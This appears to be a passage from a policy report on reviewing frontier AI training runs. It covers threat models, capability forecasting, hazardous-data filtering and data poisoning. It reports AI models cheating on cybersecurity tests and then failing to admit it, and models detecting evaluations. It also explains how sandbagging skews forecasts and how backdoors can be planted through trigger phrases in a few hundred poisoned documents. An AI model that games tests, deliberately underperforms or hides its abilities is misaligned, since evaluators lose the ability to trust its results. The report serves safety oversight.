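The median score is about 14%. Meta scored highest because it published scenarios and explained how it derived them. xAI scored well for setting out five concrete steps towards a biological or chemical weapon, the most detailed pathway in any of the frameworks, but it barely described its method. No company gave probabilities or severities for its threat models. Only Nvidia received any credit (10%) for using the findings of red-teaming, which is adversarial testing by experts, to revise its threat models.

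These scores measure what companies have promised in public. A company could have far better threat models in private, or publish a detailed one that is wrong, and its score would not show either. SaferAI disclosed that it had helped G42 write its framework. Meta and Anthropic have both since replaced the versions that the researchers scored.

A framework with a low total score can also have a strong section. Magic scored 4%, yet its framework has one of the most precise descriptions of an attacker in Zhang's survey of the same twelve companies. It describes a talented computer science undergraduate with three months and $1 million of computing. Others wrote only "terrorists" or "low-skilled actor", and Cohere, Naver and Nvidia described no particular attacker for weapons or cyber risks. A description like Magic's takes only one sentence, so the difficulty of the science is a poor explanation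 for the gaps in other frameworks.

The low scores are reasonable evidence that outsiders cannot yet judge most companies' reasoning from their frameworks, but weaker evidence that the companies have not done the reasoning. A pre-run review can establish whether a company has done this reasoning for a particular run by requiring the full threat model, including the parts the company would never publish.

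### Harms that nobody foresaw

A common objection is that a threat model covers only the harms its writers thought of. Meta concedes that "unknown unknowns" will always remain. Companies seem to do little to look for them. In the SaferAI scoring, nine of the twelve developers got 0% for processes to find unfamiliar risks before deployment, and the other three got no more than 10%. OpenAI's first framework included a dedicated team effort to find new categories of risk, but the version the researchers scored did not.

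Part of the reply is to defend what many different harms have in common. Meta reasons that many of the disasters a model outside human control might cause would involve the failure of the same few controls, so protecting those controls also helps against disasters that nobody has imagined. It therefore does not try to list every disaster. This approach works well for a model that misbehaves but less well for misuse, because a new kind of weapon might not require any control at the company to fail.

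The company can also plan for threats it did not foresee. NIST suggests giving experts access to checkpoints during training so that they can explore freely, and testing more often when forecasts are uncertain. The pre-run review could reserve staff and time for this, and name the person who must reopen the threat model if they find a threat it missed. The list may still be incomplete, so a company should never argue that a run is safe because it has dealt with every threat on it.

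Missing threats are a worse problem when the threat model is so long and careful that everyone feels it is complete. Reviewers could ask an outside specialist to spend a day listing threats without seeing the company's list. If half of the specialist's serious threats are missing from the company's list, the company has more work to do before the run.

### Publishing without helping attackers

A good threat model identifies the step that stops an attacker and the ability that would remove that obstacle, which is information an attacker could use. For this reason, Meta publishes its outcomes and scenarios but withholds the full steps and abilities. It says it is still working out how to balance openness with security.

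How much detail is dangerous differs between fields. Criminals already know the stages of a network intrusion, and defenders have published detailed accounts of them for years, so a general outline of the hospital attack would teach criminals very little. Describing an unpatched flaw in a particular system, however, could help an attacker. In biology, even a short description of the hardest step and a way around it could be harmful, because so few people have ever completed the whole process.

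Companies can write different versions of the threat model for different readers. The public version could name the victim, the type of actor, the harm and the kind of evidence that would change the company's mind. The reviewers who decide on the run need the whole pathway, with its numbers. NIST suggests sharing the most sensitive details only with the appropriate national security authorities, who may also know things about attackers that the company does not.

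Redactions can hide a weak argument as easily as a dangerous fact. Independent checks are the obvious remedy, but no developer scored above 50% for them. A company that keeps a pathway secret should at least publish who examined it, what access they had, and whether they agreed.

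## Predicting capabilities before the run

In the threat model for the hospital attack, an AI model would remove the criminals' main obstacle if it could find flaws in an unfamiliar network and combine them without expert help. A capability forecast estimates how well the finished model will do this. Reviewers need the estimate early because safeguards take time to build. A company that needs three months to protect its weights from a skilled thief has to start before it knows whether the model will be worth stealing.

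### What the forecast should state

For each ability in the threat model, the developer should give a predicted score on a named test, a range with a stated probability, the chance of crossing the capability threshold, and the date or checkpoint at which someone will compare the forecast with results. A forecast such as "the model will be somewhat better at hacking" is of little use to a reviewer because it can hardly be wrong.

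Suppose the coding model is the example run with 400 billion active parameters. The company tests the two middle steps of the hospital attack on 100 simulated networks, and its forecast might look like this:

| Item | Invented entry |
|---|---|
| Test | Getting from a staff account to the backups, unaided, with one try per network |
| Capability threshold | 50 networks out of 100 |
| Previous model | 12, or 31 after practice on similar networks |
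| Predicted score | 40 |
| 80% range | 22 to 61 |
| Chance of crossing the threshold | 27% |
| First comparison | One week into reinforcement learning |

The 27% follows from the range if the errors form a bell curve on the log-odds of the score. The company thinks the model has more than one chance in four of scoring 50 or higher, but a reviewer who saw only the predicted score of 40 might conclude that it would fall safely short.

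The forecast should state the number of tries, because that number can change the score enormously, as the calculation for Meta's tests showed. The company should keep every forecast beside its result. If fewer than eight in ten results land inside its 80% ranges, the company should widen the ranges. Few companies have trained enough frontier models to learn much this way, but a company can build a record faster by forecasting its small runs too.

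### Extrapolating loss

Pretraining loss is the easiest thing to forecast. A scaling law is a formula that a developer fits to the losses of small runs and then extends to a large one. Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, used this one:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, since nobody can predict text perfectly. The second term is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and the third is the extra loss from its limited data. A and B set how large those two terms are, while α and β set how quickly they shrink as N and D grow.

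The paper's fitted values were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. For a model with 400 billion parameters trained on 40 trillion tokens, the formula gives a loss of 1.69 + 0.046 + 0.064, or 1.80. Doubling the parameters would lower the loss by only 0.01.

Those values describe one set of texts and the methods of 2022, so a developer has to fit its own. The forecast can be sensitive to the fit. Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) refitted the formula to data reconstructed from the original paper's charts and got a floor of 1.82, which puts the example run at 1.88. The two forecasts differ by 0.08, a large gap given that, under the first fit, unlimited size and data could lower the forecast by only 0.11.

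OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes the best-known success. OpenAI fitted a simpler formula, with compute in place of parameters and tokens, to runs that used at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and accurately predicted the final loss. It also predicted how often GPT-4 would solve a set of coding problems, using runs with at most a thousandth of the compute. For this test, it excluded the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The predictions held up well except on the easiest group, where GPT-4 did worse than predicted.

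Larger models had been doing worse than smaller ones on another test, which checks whether a model judges a bet by its odds or by its outcome, but GPT-4 reversed that trend. OpenAI made its loss prediction shortly after the run began and registered the coding prediction before the run ended. Both predictions used only earlier information, but neither had been written down when the company decided to train the model. Marin's published prediction is a clearer example because it was made before its run.

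Extending a trend over time is much riskier than fitting a scaling law. At the two rates that Cotra and Denain measured, someone who extended OpenAI's old trend from February to November 2026 would have missed by about 0.10, more than the whole improvement from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 (about 0.08). OpenAI's own researchers would presumably have done better, since they knew what compute and methods were coming. This is one reason to have the developer write the forecast and outsiders check it.

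### From loss to task scores

Loss doesn't directly measure whether a model can do something specific, such as break into a hospital's network, so the developer still has to predict the model's capabilities. Small improvements in the reliability of each step can greatly increase success on long tasks. If an intrusion takes 20 steps and the model completes each with probability 0.90, it finishes 12% of the time. At 0.95 it finishes 36% of the time, and at 0.98, 67%.

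A common approach is to fit an S-shaped curve that turns loss into a score, such as:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(60 × (L − 0.80)))

In a hypothetical example, a predicted loss of 0.80 gives a score of 50%, but an error of 0.02 either way moves the score to 77% or 23%. A loss forecast that looks excellent can therefore leave reviewers with almost no idea whether the model will cross a threshold.

Researchers disagree about how well such predictions work. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) reanalyzed existing data and found that task performance closely followed a straight-line trend, after a suitable transformation, in only 39% of cases. Seemingly harmless changes to an experiment could completely alter the trend. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) cites a finding by Liu and colleagues that two models can have nearly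 the same loss but quite different abilities.

*Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) reports more encouraging results. Its method predicts benchmark accuracy directly from the pretraining budget, without first predicting loss, and accuracy on several popular benchmarks followed the predicted curve. The paper also extends the formula to different ratios of tokens to parameters and to repeated attempts at coding problems. However, popular benchmarks may simply be among the tasks that scale predictably. Before relying on such a curve, a developer should check whether it would have predicted the scores of the developer's earlier models on the benchmark being forecast.

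Another option is to forecast without a fixed formula. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) describes a small neural network that learned from published checkpoints how scores tend to develop. Its predictions of accuracy on 66 tasks were off by 1.99 percentage points on average, compared with 3.56 for S-shaped curves. The network relies partly on scores a model has already achieved, so it is better suited to updating a forecast during a run than to making the first one. The average error could also be small even if the error on the one task in the threat model is large. Accuracy on some of the tasks levelled off or fell as models grew.

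None of these methods helps with an ability that nobody has thought to test. OpenAI's Pachocki says it was not obvious beforehand that major advances in cybersecurity and mathematics would appear at the loss levels where they did. In Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, he adds that the company may not be testing for whatever comes next. A forecast of unusually low loss is therefore a reason to set aside time for open-ended testing, even if every predicted score looks harmless.

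### Testing and training weaker models

Tests of weaker models provide more direct evidence. Shevlane and colleagues recommend testing models from previous runs and the experimental models leading up to the new run, then using the results to forecast the new model's. They also recommend looking for areas where larger models behave worse, since more scale could aggravate the problem.

Tests differ in how closely they resemble the threat. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) describes three kinds. The simplest compares models' scores on standard benchmarks. A bottleneck assessment, such as the hospital test, checks for one ability that experts think is holding attackers back. A threat simulation runs through a large part of the attack, with and without the model. A company could run a benchmark on dozens of small models and fit a trend to the results, but it could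 run a full simulation on only one or two, so the most realistic tests usually produce the fewest data points.

The Forum warns that benchmark results may be uninformative for an early-stage model before fine-tuning. A small model that scores zero may lack the skill or may need only some fine-tuning to show it. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned small models on a task with varying amounts of data, which made the skill appear in weaker models than it otherwise would. From that pattern, they estimated how large a model would have to be to show the skill without the extra training. In some cases, they could predict whether models trained with up to four times the compute would have the skill.

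Predicting the capabilities of a model trained with up to four times more compute is enough for some decisions. If the example developer's previous model took 5 × 10^25 FLOP to pretrain, the new pretraining stage is less than twice as large, which is within that range. But the researchers used four ordinary language tests, and their method works only "in some cases", so developers shouldn't expect it to be as accurate for hacking or biology. Fine-tuning a model on a dangerous task also makes the model more dangerous, so the team should isolate it accordingly.

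The coding company's most useful evidence is probably the previous model's score of 31 after more practice of the right kind. The new model will get that practice too and will have a stronger base, so it could plausibly do much better. Without this experiment, the company might have extended a line through its older models' scores and predicted about 20.

Testers also need to check how a model got its score. AISI put five leading models through 475 cybersecurity test runs each, and all five cheated in some runs, for example by looking up answers or attacking the test software. Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026) reports AISI's concern that cheating can make a model look more capable than it is. If four of the previous model's 12 successes came from leaked answers, the true starting point for the prediction is 8. Testers need to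 read the logs and can't rely on asking the model, because the models admitted wrongdoing less than half the time.

### Why reinforcement learning and tools widen the range

Forecasts based on pretraining loss work best for the model as it is at the end of pretraining, and Kaplan recommends loss for that purpose. They can miss gains that developers make afterward. Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI's pretraining improved little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, so almost all of the company's gains from 2023 to late 2025 came from post-training and reasoning. Forecasts based on loss would have predicted almost no improvement in those models.

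Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) also reports strong evidence of acceleration, driven by reasoning models, on three of four capability measures. In April, the research group fitted several curves to the history of each measure and compared how well the curves predicted data not used to fit them.

Reinforcement learning can follow its own scaling law. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one chip) comparing training recipes. With a stable recipe, they fitted an S-shaped curve to the early part of a run and successfully predicted its performance at 100,000 GPU-hours. Before a large run, a developer could therefore run a small stage and extrapolate. However, the researchers only predicted scores on held-out problems of the same kind as the training problems.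 A company that trains a model to repair software also wants to know how much better the model will get at breaking into hospital computer systems, which the curve does not predict.

Tools add a different kind of uncertainty because a developer can change them after the forecast. The same weights may score 12 with a command line and 25 with a library of attack software and a day to work. The forecast should therefore assume the most helpful set-up the company or an attacker is likely to use, including several copies of the model working together.

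AI's own contribution to research may be the hardest influence to predict. METR studied Anthropic for 11 weeks and estimated that the capability scores of Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Extending the old trend for a year would have predicted only about half of the actual gain. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, so a forecast based on compute would also have missed it.

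Outsiders will struggle to check such estimates. METR reports in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. The people who review a run need to see this kind of evidence even if the public cannot.

### Asking experts

Experts can allow for new tasks and tools that no scaling law includes, but their record on forecasting dangerous capabilities is not reassuring. In a 2025 study, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters (people with excellent records in forecasting contests) when a model would match a top team of virologists on a laboratory troubleshooting test. Most did not expect it until after 2030, but testing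 by SecureBio indicated that OpenAI's o3 had done it by April 2025.

People who follow AI closely have made similar mistakes. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, while METR estimated about 2. Greenblatt may not have been far off, though, because METR's range for the overall pace of progress started at about 1.3, the top of his forecast.

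The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test* reports that the speed of progress also caught a test builder, AISI, off guard. The institute spent five months designing, building and securing its hardest simulated company network, and OpenAI's models solved it on its first use. GPT-6.2 Astra took just over five hours. Once a model solves the whole test, its score gives only a lower limit on its ability, so a company should have a harder version ready before it forecasts a score near 100%.

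These errors all ran in the same direction, but they are a handful of cases that people noticed because they were surprising. They justify asking experts for a range as well as a best guess, and paying attention to its upper end, but not doubling every estimate. The company could ask five people from outside the training team to write down their forecasts separately before discussing them. If four say 35 and one says 70, the average of 42 would hide the disagreement, so the reviewers should hear from the one who said 70, who may know something about the new training tasks that the others missed.

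### When models suspect a test

All these methods assume that a weaker model shows testers what it can do. In 96% of runs in one of AISI's pre-release tests, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading that reasoning.

A model that wonders whether it is in a test may still try its hardest, so the 96% figure doesn't mean that 96% of the results are wrong. Anthropic's narrower measure counts a transcript only if the model's internal activity connects awareness of a test to a choice it made. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, reports that 43% of the audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2 met this standard, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. These were audits of behaviour, where awareness might make a model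 act more cautiously. cheema mainly objects that Anthropic did not report how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction, so nobody can correct the results for it.

The main worry for a capability forecast is sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does worse than it could. Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* says that Anthropic's 2026 risk report treats sandbagging as a possibility. A person could instruct a model to underperform, or the model could choose to, perhaps to improve its chances of release or reduce the monitoring it faces.

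Sandbagging causes larger errors when testers extrapolate from the result. Suppose two successive models can solve 4 and 18 of the 100 networks, but the second holds back and solves only 12. If testers assume the score will grow by the same factor again, they will forecast 36 for the next model instead of 81. Hiding 6 points has made the forecast 45 points too low. More capable models also tend to be better at recognising tests, so the newest precursor, which ought to be the best guide to the planned model, may be the least reliable.

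Testers can respond by fine-tuning the precursor on the task, since rewarding a model for success makes it harder for the model to keep holding back. They can also make the tests more realistic, which Anthropic is working on, though it concedes that its ways of measuring test awareness are imperfect. A third option is to read the model's reasoning, which has provided much of what researchers know about sandbagging, according to IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness*. But AISI's pre-release testing suggests that this source is becoming less dependable. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that let people monitor models are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

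IAPS also points out that Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex helped debug the software that tested them. Reviewers should ask whether a precursor helped build its own tests and, if it did, have someone else check the work.

Once testers have ruled out cheating, a high score proves that the model has the ability, but a low score does not prove that the model lacks it, because the model may not have used it in that test. Reviewers should give a low score less weight the more the model seemed to detect that it was being tested.

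### Acting on a wide range

The coding company's range of 22 to 61 includes the threshold of 50, and more analysis may not narrow it much. The company could run a tenth of the reinforcement-learning stage as a trial. This would take 3 × 10^24 FLOP, about 2.4% of the whole run's compute, and the company would probably learn more from it than from another month of curve-fitting. If the range still includes the threshold after the trial, the company needs a safety margin.

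The company can calculate the margin instead of choosing a round number. The reinforcement-learning stage would take about four weeks at the speed of pretraining. Suppose the company expects a score of 15 when the stage begins. The model would have to gain about 11.5 points a week to reach 61, the top of the range. Testers save a checkpoint every two days and need five days to run the test and read the logs, so the model could train for a week beyond the point where it should have triggered a warning. The company therefore needs a margin of 12 points for the delay and about 8 more for chance variation on 100 networks, so it should act at 30 instead of 50.

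With weekly checkpoints, the model could train for up to 12 days before anyone knew, and the action level would have to fall to about 22. More frequent checkpoints let the company train further before reaching the action level, which is a good argument to make to a team that sees testing as a delay. Neither figure allows for sandbagging or a sudden jump in ability, so both are probably too generous.

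The company forecasts about a 75% chance that the model will score above 30. The plan will therefore most likely lead to a pause, and it would make little sense to start the run without being ready for one. The company could finish the safeguards for a score of 61 before the reinforcement-learning stage, or cut the training tasks that teach hacking and make a new forecast.

There is a 73% chance that the model never crosses the threshold, in which case preparing for the upper end would prove unnecessary. How much to prepare in advance depends on the safeguard. Security for the weights has to be in place before the run, because a thief could take them during it and nobody could get them back. Filters on customers' requests can wait for checkpoint results, since customers won't have the model for months. The company also gives the model a 10% chance of scoring above 61, so preparing for that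 score doesn't cover the worst case.

An honest forecast may sometimes range from 5 to 95, especially for a new kind of training or an ability that only recently became measurable. Reviewers should then assume that the model will cross the threshold, because otherwise the developer that knew least about its model would get approval most easily.

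## Planning the training data

The coding company could lower its hacking forecast by changing its data plan to cut the tasks that teach hacking. Reviewers can check the data plan more directly than the forecast, because they can already examine most of the pretraining data, while the model doesn't exist yet.

The plan should cover more than pretraining data. Uuk and colleagues define data curation as carefully selecting data before every stage of development, including fine-tuning, to remove high-risk content and keep quality high.

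### What the plan should contain

The table gives invented entries for the coding model, which will learn from 40 trillion tokens of pretraining data.

| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Sources and rights | 214 sources, each with its licence, the date of the copy and who could have edited it |
| Share by type | Web pages 22 trillion tokens, code 9 trillion, books and papers 3 trillion, synthetic text 6 trillion; no genetic sequences |
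| Hazardous material | Remove working attack code and weapons-related biology; keep descriptions of flaws that already have repairs |
| Protection from tampering | A digital fingerprint of every file; two people approve any change |
| Synthetic data | All written by the previous model, then filtered like everything else |
| Training environments and reward rules | 20,000 environments, of which 500 teach hacking; reward only if hidden tests pass |
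| Held-out test data | The 100 simulated networks used for the forecast, and anything copied from them |
| Record of changes | Date, reason and approver for each change; new types of data go back to the reviewers |

The plan should give amounts in tokens because a small percentage of a large run can still be a lot of data. In this run, 0.1% of the data is 40 billion tokens. Training on that many tokens of genetic sequences would have taken about 10^23 FLOP.

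Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*, proposes that companies share a description of the pretraining data with the public or a trusted government before a run. The description would include how much biological sequence data the dataset contains and what the company has done to prevent tampering. Belfield points out that outsiders could also check the size of the dataset against the planned compute. In the example run, 9.6 × 10^25 FLOP and 400 billion parameters imply 40 trillion tokens. If the plan accounts for only 30 trillion, the company may intend to repeat some of them, or it may have left something out.

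Belfield also explains why companies resist publishing such descriptions. Some have paid rights-holders for data or built valuable datasets of their own, and critics allege that openness would expose copyrighted material and help people sue. These are reasons to keep the plan confidential, but not to withhold it from reviewers, who need far more detail than the public summary of training content that the EU requires. Good records of rights also help with safety, because a company that knows which source each file came from can remove exactly the files from a source that later proves illegal or dangerous.

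Synthetic data needs its own entry because the model that generated it may have been trained on text that the company now wants to exclude. The coding company's previous model might have been trained on a lot of working attack code and could reproduce some of it in the new dataset. The plan should therefore name the model, describe its training data, and require the filter to be applied to its output.

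### Removing hazardous text

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether a developer can keep a model from learning a dangerous subject by removing the relevant text before training. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. As a stand-in for weapons knowledge, they targeted related biology that is fairly harmless in itself.

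The filter had one or two stages. In the first, a language model compiled a list of suspicious terms from 24,453 biology documents, and a word search flagged documents containing at least two of them. The search cleared about 92% of the pretraining documents with almost no compute. A second stage could use a small classifier to select which of the remaining documents to remove.

In the main part of pretraining, the researchers removed every document the word search had flagged (8.4% of documents) without using the classifier. For the last 50 billion tokens, which contained more specialised material, one version again removed every flagged document (9.4%), while the other used the classifier and removed 5%.

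The filtered models scored about as well as random guessing when they had to judge each possible answer separately. On ordinary multiple-choice questions they did worse than the unfiltered model, as intended, but the best methods applied after training reduced scores further. Filtering did not appear to lower scores on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading. The researchers first had to repair the biology test, because always choosing the longest answer scored 46% on the original version.

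The classifier used 0.83% as much compute as training, and the whole filtering process took a day and a half on 80 chips. At the same rate, filtering 40 trillion tokens would take about 8,700 chip-days, or 0.3% of the 2.8 million chip-days that the example run needs for pretraining. The compute required is therefore a poor reason not to filter.

Anthropic's results were more modest. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) tried to remove information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from pretraining data. They compared six detection methods by F1 score, which combines the share of hazardous text a filter catches with the share of flagged text that is actually hazardous. Asking Claude 3.5 Sonnet to judge each document scored 0.96 out of 1 but was too expensive for the whole dataset, so the researchers used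 a much smaller, specially trained model that scored 0.94.

The filter reduced the trained model's score on hazardous questions from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would score 25%, so the filter removed a third of the model's advantage over guessing. Scores for general knowledge, prose and code did not drop significantly, and the results for mathematics were noisy. Because the unfiltered model scored little better than guessing, this is weak evidence about a frontier model that would score highly without the filter.

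Chen and colleagues also tried having Claude 3.5 Sonnet confirm the smaller model's flags. This slightly increased the trained model's hazardous knowledge, even though Claude had performed best in the comparison. The researchers suspect the comparison was misleading because a language model had written the test documents, which may not have resembled real training data. A developer should therefore measure its filter on labelled samples from the dataset it will train on.

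#### Larger models

The 2026 experiments tried new methods and measured how the effect of filtering changes with model size, but their models were no larger. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters and used medicine as the subject to remove. They filtered individual tokens, so a news article could stay in the dataset without its sentence about a disease. At the largest size, an unfiltered model needed only about 1/7,000 of the compute to match the token-filtered model on medical text, compared with about 1/30 to match a model trained with whole documents removed. Token filtering slightly reduced the models' knowledge of biology but not of more distant subjects.

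The filtering method also affected later safety training. When the researchers taught the models to refuse medical questions, the models trained with whole documents removed refused harmless questions almost as often as medical ones. The models trained with medical tokens replaced by a blank marker learned to tell the two apart well. Reviewers should ask how the company will teach the model to respond to questions about the missing subject.

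In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026), Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues trained models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters. As model size increased, models trained on filtered data did increasingly worse on the removed subjects than models trained on unfiltered data, but stayed close to them on other subjects. The researchers suggest that small models mostly learn how language works in general, which they can learn from any text, while larger models learn more of the specialised facts that a filter removes.

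This trend is encouraging, but the example model has 58 times as many active parameters as the models in *Deep Ignorance*. Roland and colleagues did not test whether the trend continues at the frontier. Rathi and Radford warn that it could reverse, because a sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples that filtering misses. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) treats this as an open question and cites a 2025 finding that one filter was ineffective when applied to gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model family.

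The company could gather some evidence itself using the small trial models it will train anyway. At each of three sizes, it could train one model on filtered data and one on unfiltered data, then check whether the gap between them grows with model size.

#### Knowledge and behaviour

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that filtering training data is more effective against broad fields of knowledge than against narrower behaviours. A plausible explanation from O'Brien and colleagues is that precise scientific facts come from a small number of documents, while a tendency such as rudeness or willingness to help with a crime can develop without any particular facts.

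The coding company should expect less from its filter than a company worried about biology. It can remove working attack code, but the model will still learn to find flaws from the ordinary code it needs to learn how to repair them. Roland and colleagues acknowledge that clean separation may be impossible when wanted and unwanted abilities overlap. Cybersecurity was one of the subjects they removed, but they measured how well models predicted text about it, not whether the models could break into systems.

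A filtered model can still use information it is given. When O'Brien and colleagues supplied a passage containing the answer, their filtered models did well on the biology questions. A web search tool could therefore undo part of the filter's effect, although a person with the same tool could find the passage too. Later fine-tuning can also restore removed knowledge, so filtering should never be the only safeguard.

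O'Brien and colleagues mixed deliberately incorrect biology into the training data of some models, expecting to confuse them further, but this often raised their scores on the hazardous questions. They suspect that the false documents still made the models familiar enough with the subject to exploit weaknesses in the test.

Developers rarely publish enough detail for outsiders to judge their data filters. O'Brien and colleagues found that several frontier developers mentioned filtering hazardous data, but none gave precise details of what they removed, how much they removed, or how well the filtering worked. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists duplicates, personal data and sexual content among the material removed, and describes tailored detection of individual harms as future work. A reviewer could not tell from this description how much weapons-related text remained.

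### What a filter leaves behind

If 0.01% of the example run's 40 trillion tokens are hazardous, the data contains 4 billion hazardous tokens. A filter that catches 95% of them leaves 200 million, about as much text as 2,000 books. If the filter also wrongly flags 1% of harmless tokens, it discards about 400 billion of them, so fewer than 1% of the tokens it removes are hazardous.

The company can adjust the filter, but each adjustment has a price.

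| Filter | Hazardous tokens left | Harmless tokens discarded |
|---|---|---|
| Catches 95%, with 1% false alarms | 200 million | 400 billion |
| The same, plus a second check of everything flagged | 390 million | 20 billion |
| Stricter: catches 99%, with 5% false alarms | 40 million | 2 trillion |

The second check in this example also catches 95% of hazardous text and wrongly flags 5% of the harmless text it sees. It restores most of the harmless text that the first check wrongly flagged, but it nearly doubles the amount of hazardous text left in the training data because it also clears some text that the first check correctly flagged.

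Removing 400 billion harmless tokens, 1% of the data, would raise the pretraining loss by only about 0.0002 under the scaling law that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted in 2022. The larger problem is that false alarms cluster in subjects close to the hazardous one. If ordinary biology and medicine make up 800 billion tokens and half the false alarms fall there, the filter removes a quarter of the training data on those subjects. Reviewers should ask for test results in these neighbouring subjects as well as an overall average.

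The 200 million remaining tokens matter because they can contain more than 5% of the hazardous facts, since the same fact may appear in many documents. If 20 documents explain a fact in different words and the filter has an independent 5% chance of missing each one, the chance that at least one gets through is 64%. One mention may not be enough for the model to learn the fact, but Rathi and Radford fear that larger models will learn better from so few mentions.

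Experiments confirm that filtering works less well when it misses hazardous material. Rathi and Radford deliberately added mistakes to their filter's labels and found that even a small increase in errors made filtering much less effective. Roland and colleagues left half of their training data unlabelled, so the filter missed the hazardous text in that half. The resulting models predicted text on the removed subjects as well as an unfiltered model that had completed 85% of its training. The researchers also tested a method that steers hazardous text into separate parts of the network, which the developer can later switch off. With half the labels missing, models trained this way did only as well on those subjects as an unfiltered model that had completed 60% of its training.

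The company may also be wrong about how much hazardous text it started with. If the true share is 0.1% instead of 0.01%, the first filter leaves 2 billion tokens. A random check of the filtered data is unlikely to reveal the mistake. At the original share, only about one token in 200,000 that passes the filter is hazardous, so staff who read 10,000 random documents would have about a 5% chance of finding one. They would learn more by hiding several hundred known hazardous documents in the dataset, in varied wording and languages, and counting how many the filter finds. They must then remove the ones it missed before training.

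### Leaving out viral genomes

Filtering training data is simpler for biology models because databases already label genetic sequences by organism. A developer can exclude a whole category without judging what each document means.

Evo 2 is a model that learns to predict the next letter in a DNA sequence. According to *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (2026), its developers trained it on 9 trillion letters but excluded the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group of organisms that includes animals, plants and fungi. *The time window before biological AI spreads* notes that the exclusion made the model worse at predictions about human viruses. The developers chose to exclude these genomes before training a model whose weights they would publish, when the choice could do the most good.

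Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues measured the effect of such exclusions more carefully in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026). They trained protein sequence models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters, some on unfiltered data and some on data with viral proteins removed. In one test, the models predicted how mutations would affect a protein. As model size increased, the filtered models improved only 36% as much as the unfiltered ones on viral proteins, but 99% as much on other proteins.

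The first figure has a wide 95% confidence interval, from 13% to 60%, and the average also obscures large differences between viruses. Most of the drop came from one family, the retroviruses, and some other families showed almost no change. A developer that reported only the average could easily believe its filter protected against a virus on which it had little effect. The developer should therefore list the viruses of concern in the data plan and commit to reporting a separate result for each.

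The company designing viral shells for gene therapy couldn't copy Evo 2's rule, because it needs data on some viruses that infect people. Maiwald and colleagues used nested exclusions, the broadest covering all viral proteins and their close relatives, and the narrowest covering proteins from viruses that infect humans. The company could likewise start with the broadest exclusion and add back only the families its shells require, which would give reviewers a short list of exceptions to question.

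### Poisoned documents

Data poisoning means deliberately adding material to the training data to make a model misbehave. One form creates a backdoor, so that the model behaves normally until someone uses a secret trigger phrase. Ordinary tests may never include the phrase, so a poisoned model can pass them all.

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that an attacker needs roughly the same number of poisoned documents however large the training set is. Researchers had assumed that the attacker must control a fixed percentage of the data, which would make large models very hard to poison. The team, from Anthropic, AISI and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each model's training data, each containing a trigger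 phrase followed by gibberish.

A hundred poisoned documents were not enough, but 250 made models of every size produce gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the data for the largest model. The researchers saw the same pattern in fine-tuning, where increasing the number of harmless examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely affected the attack's success.

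The figure of 250 may not apply to every model and attack. Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour, and the example run has about 150 times as much data as the largest experiment. The researchers did not test whether their backdoors would survive realistic safety training, and in a related experiment, further training on clean data slowly weakened a backdoor. Even so, adding more clean data doesn't reliably dilute the poison, which is the finding that matters for a data plan.

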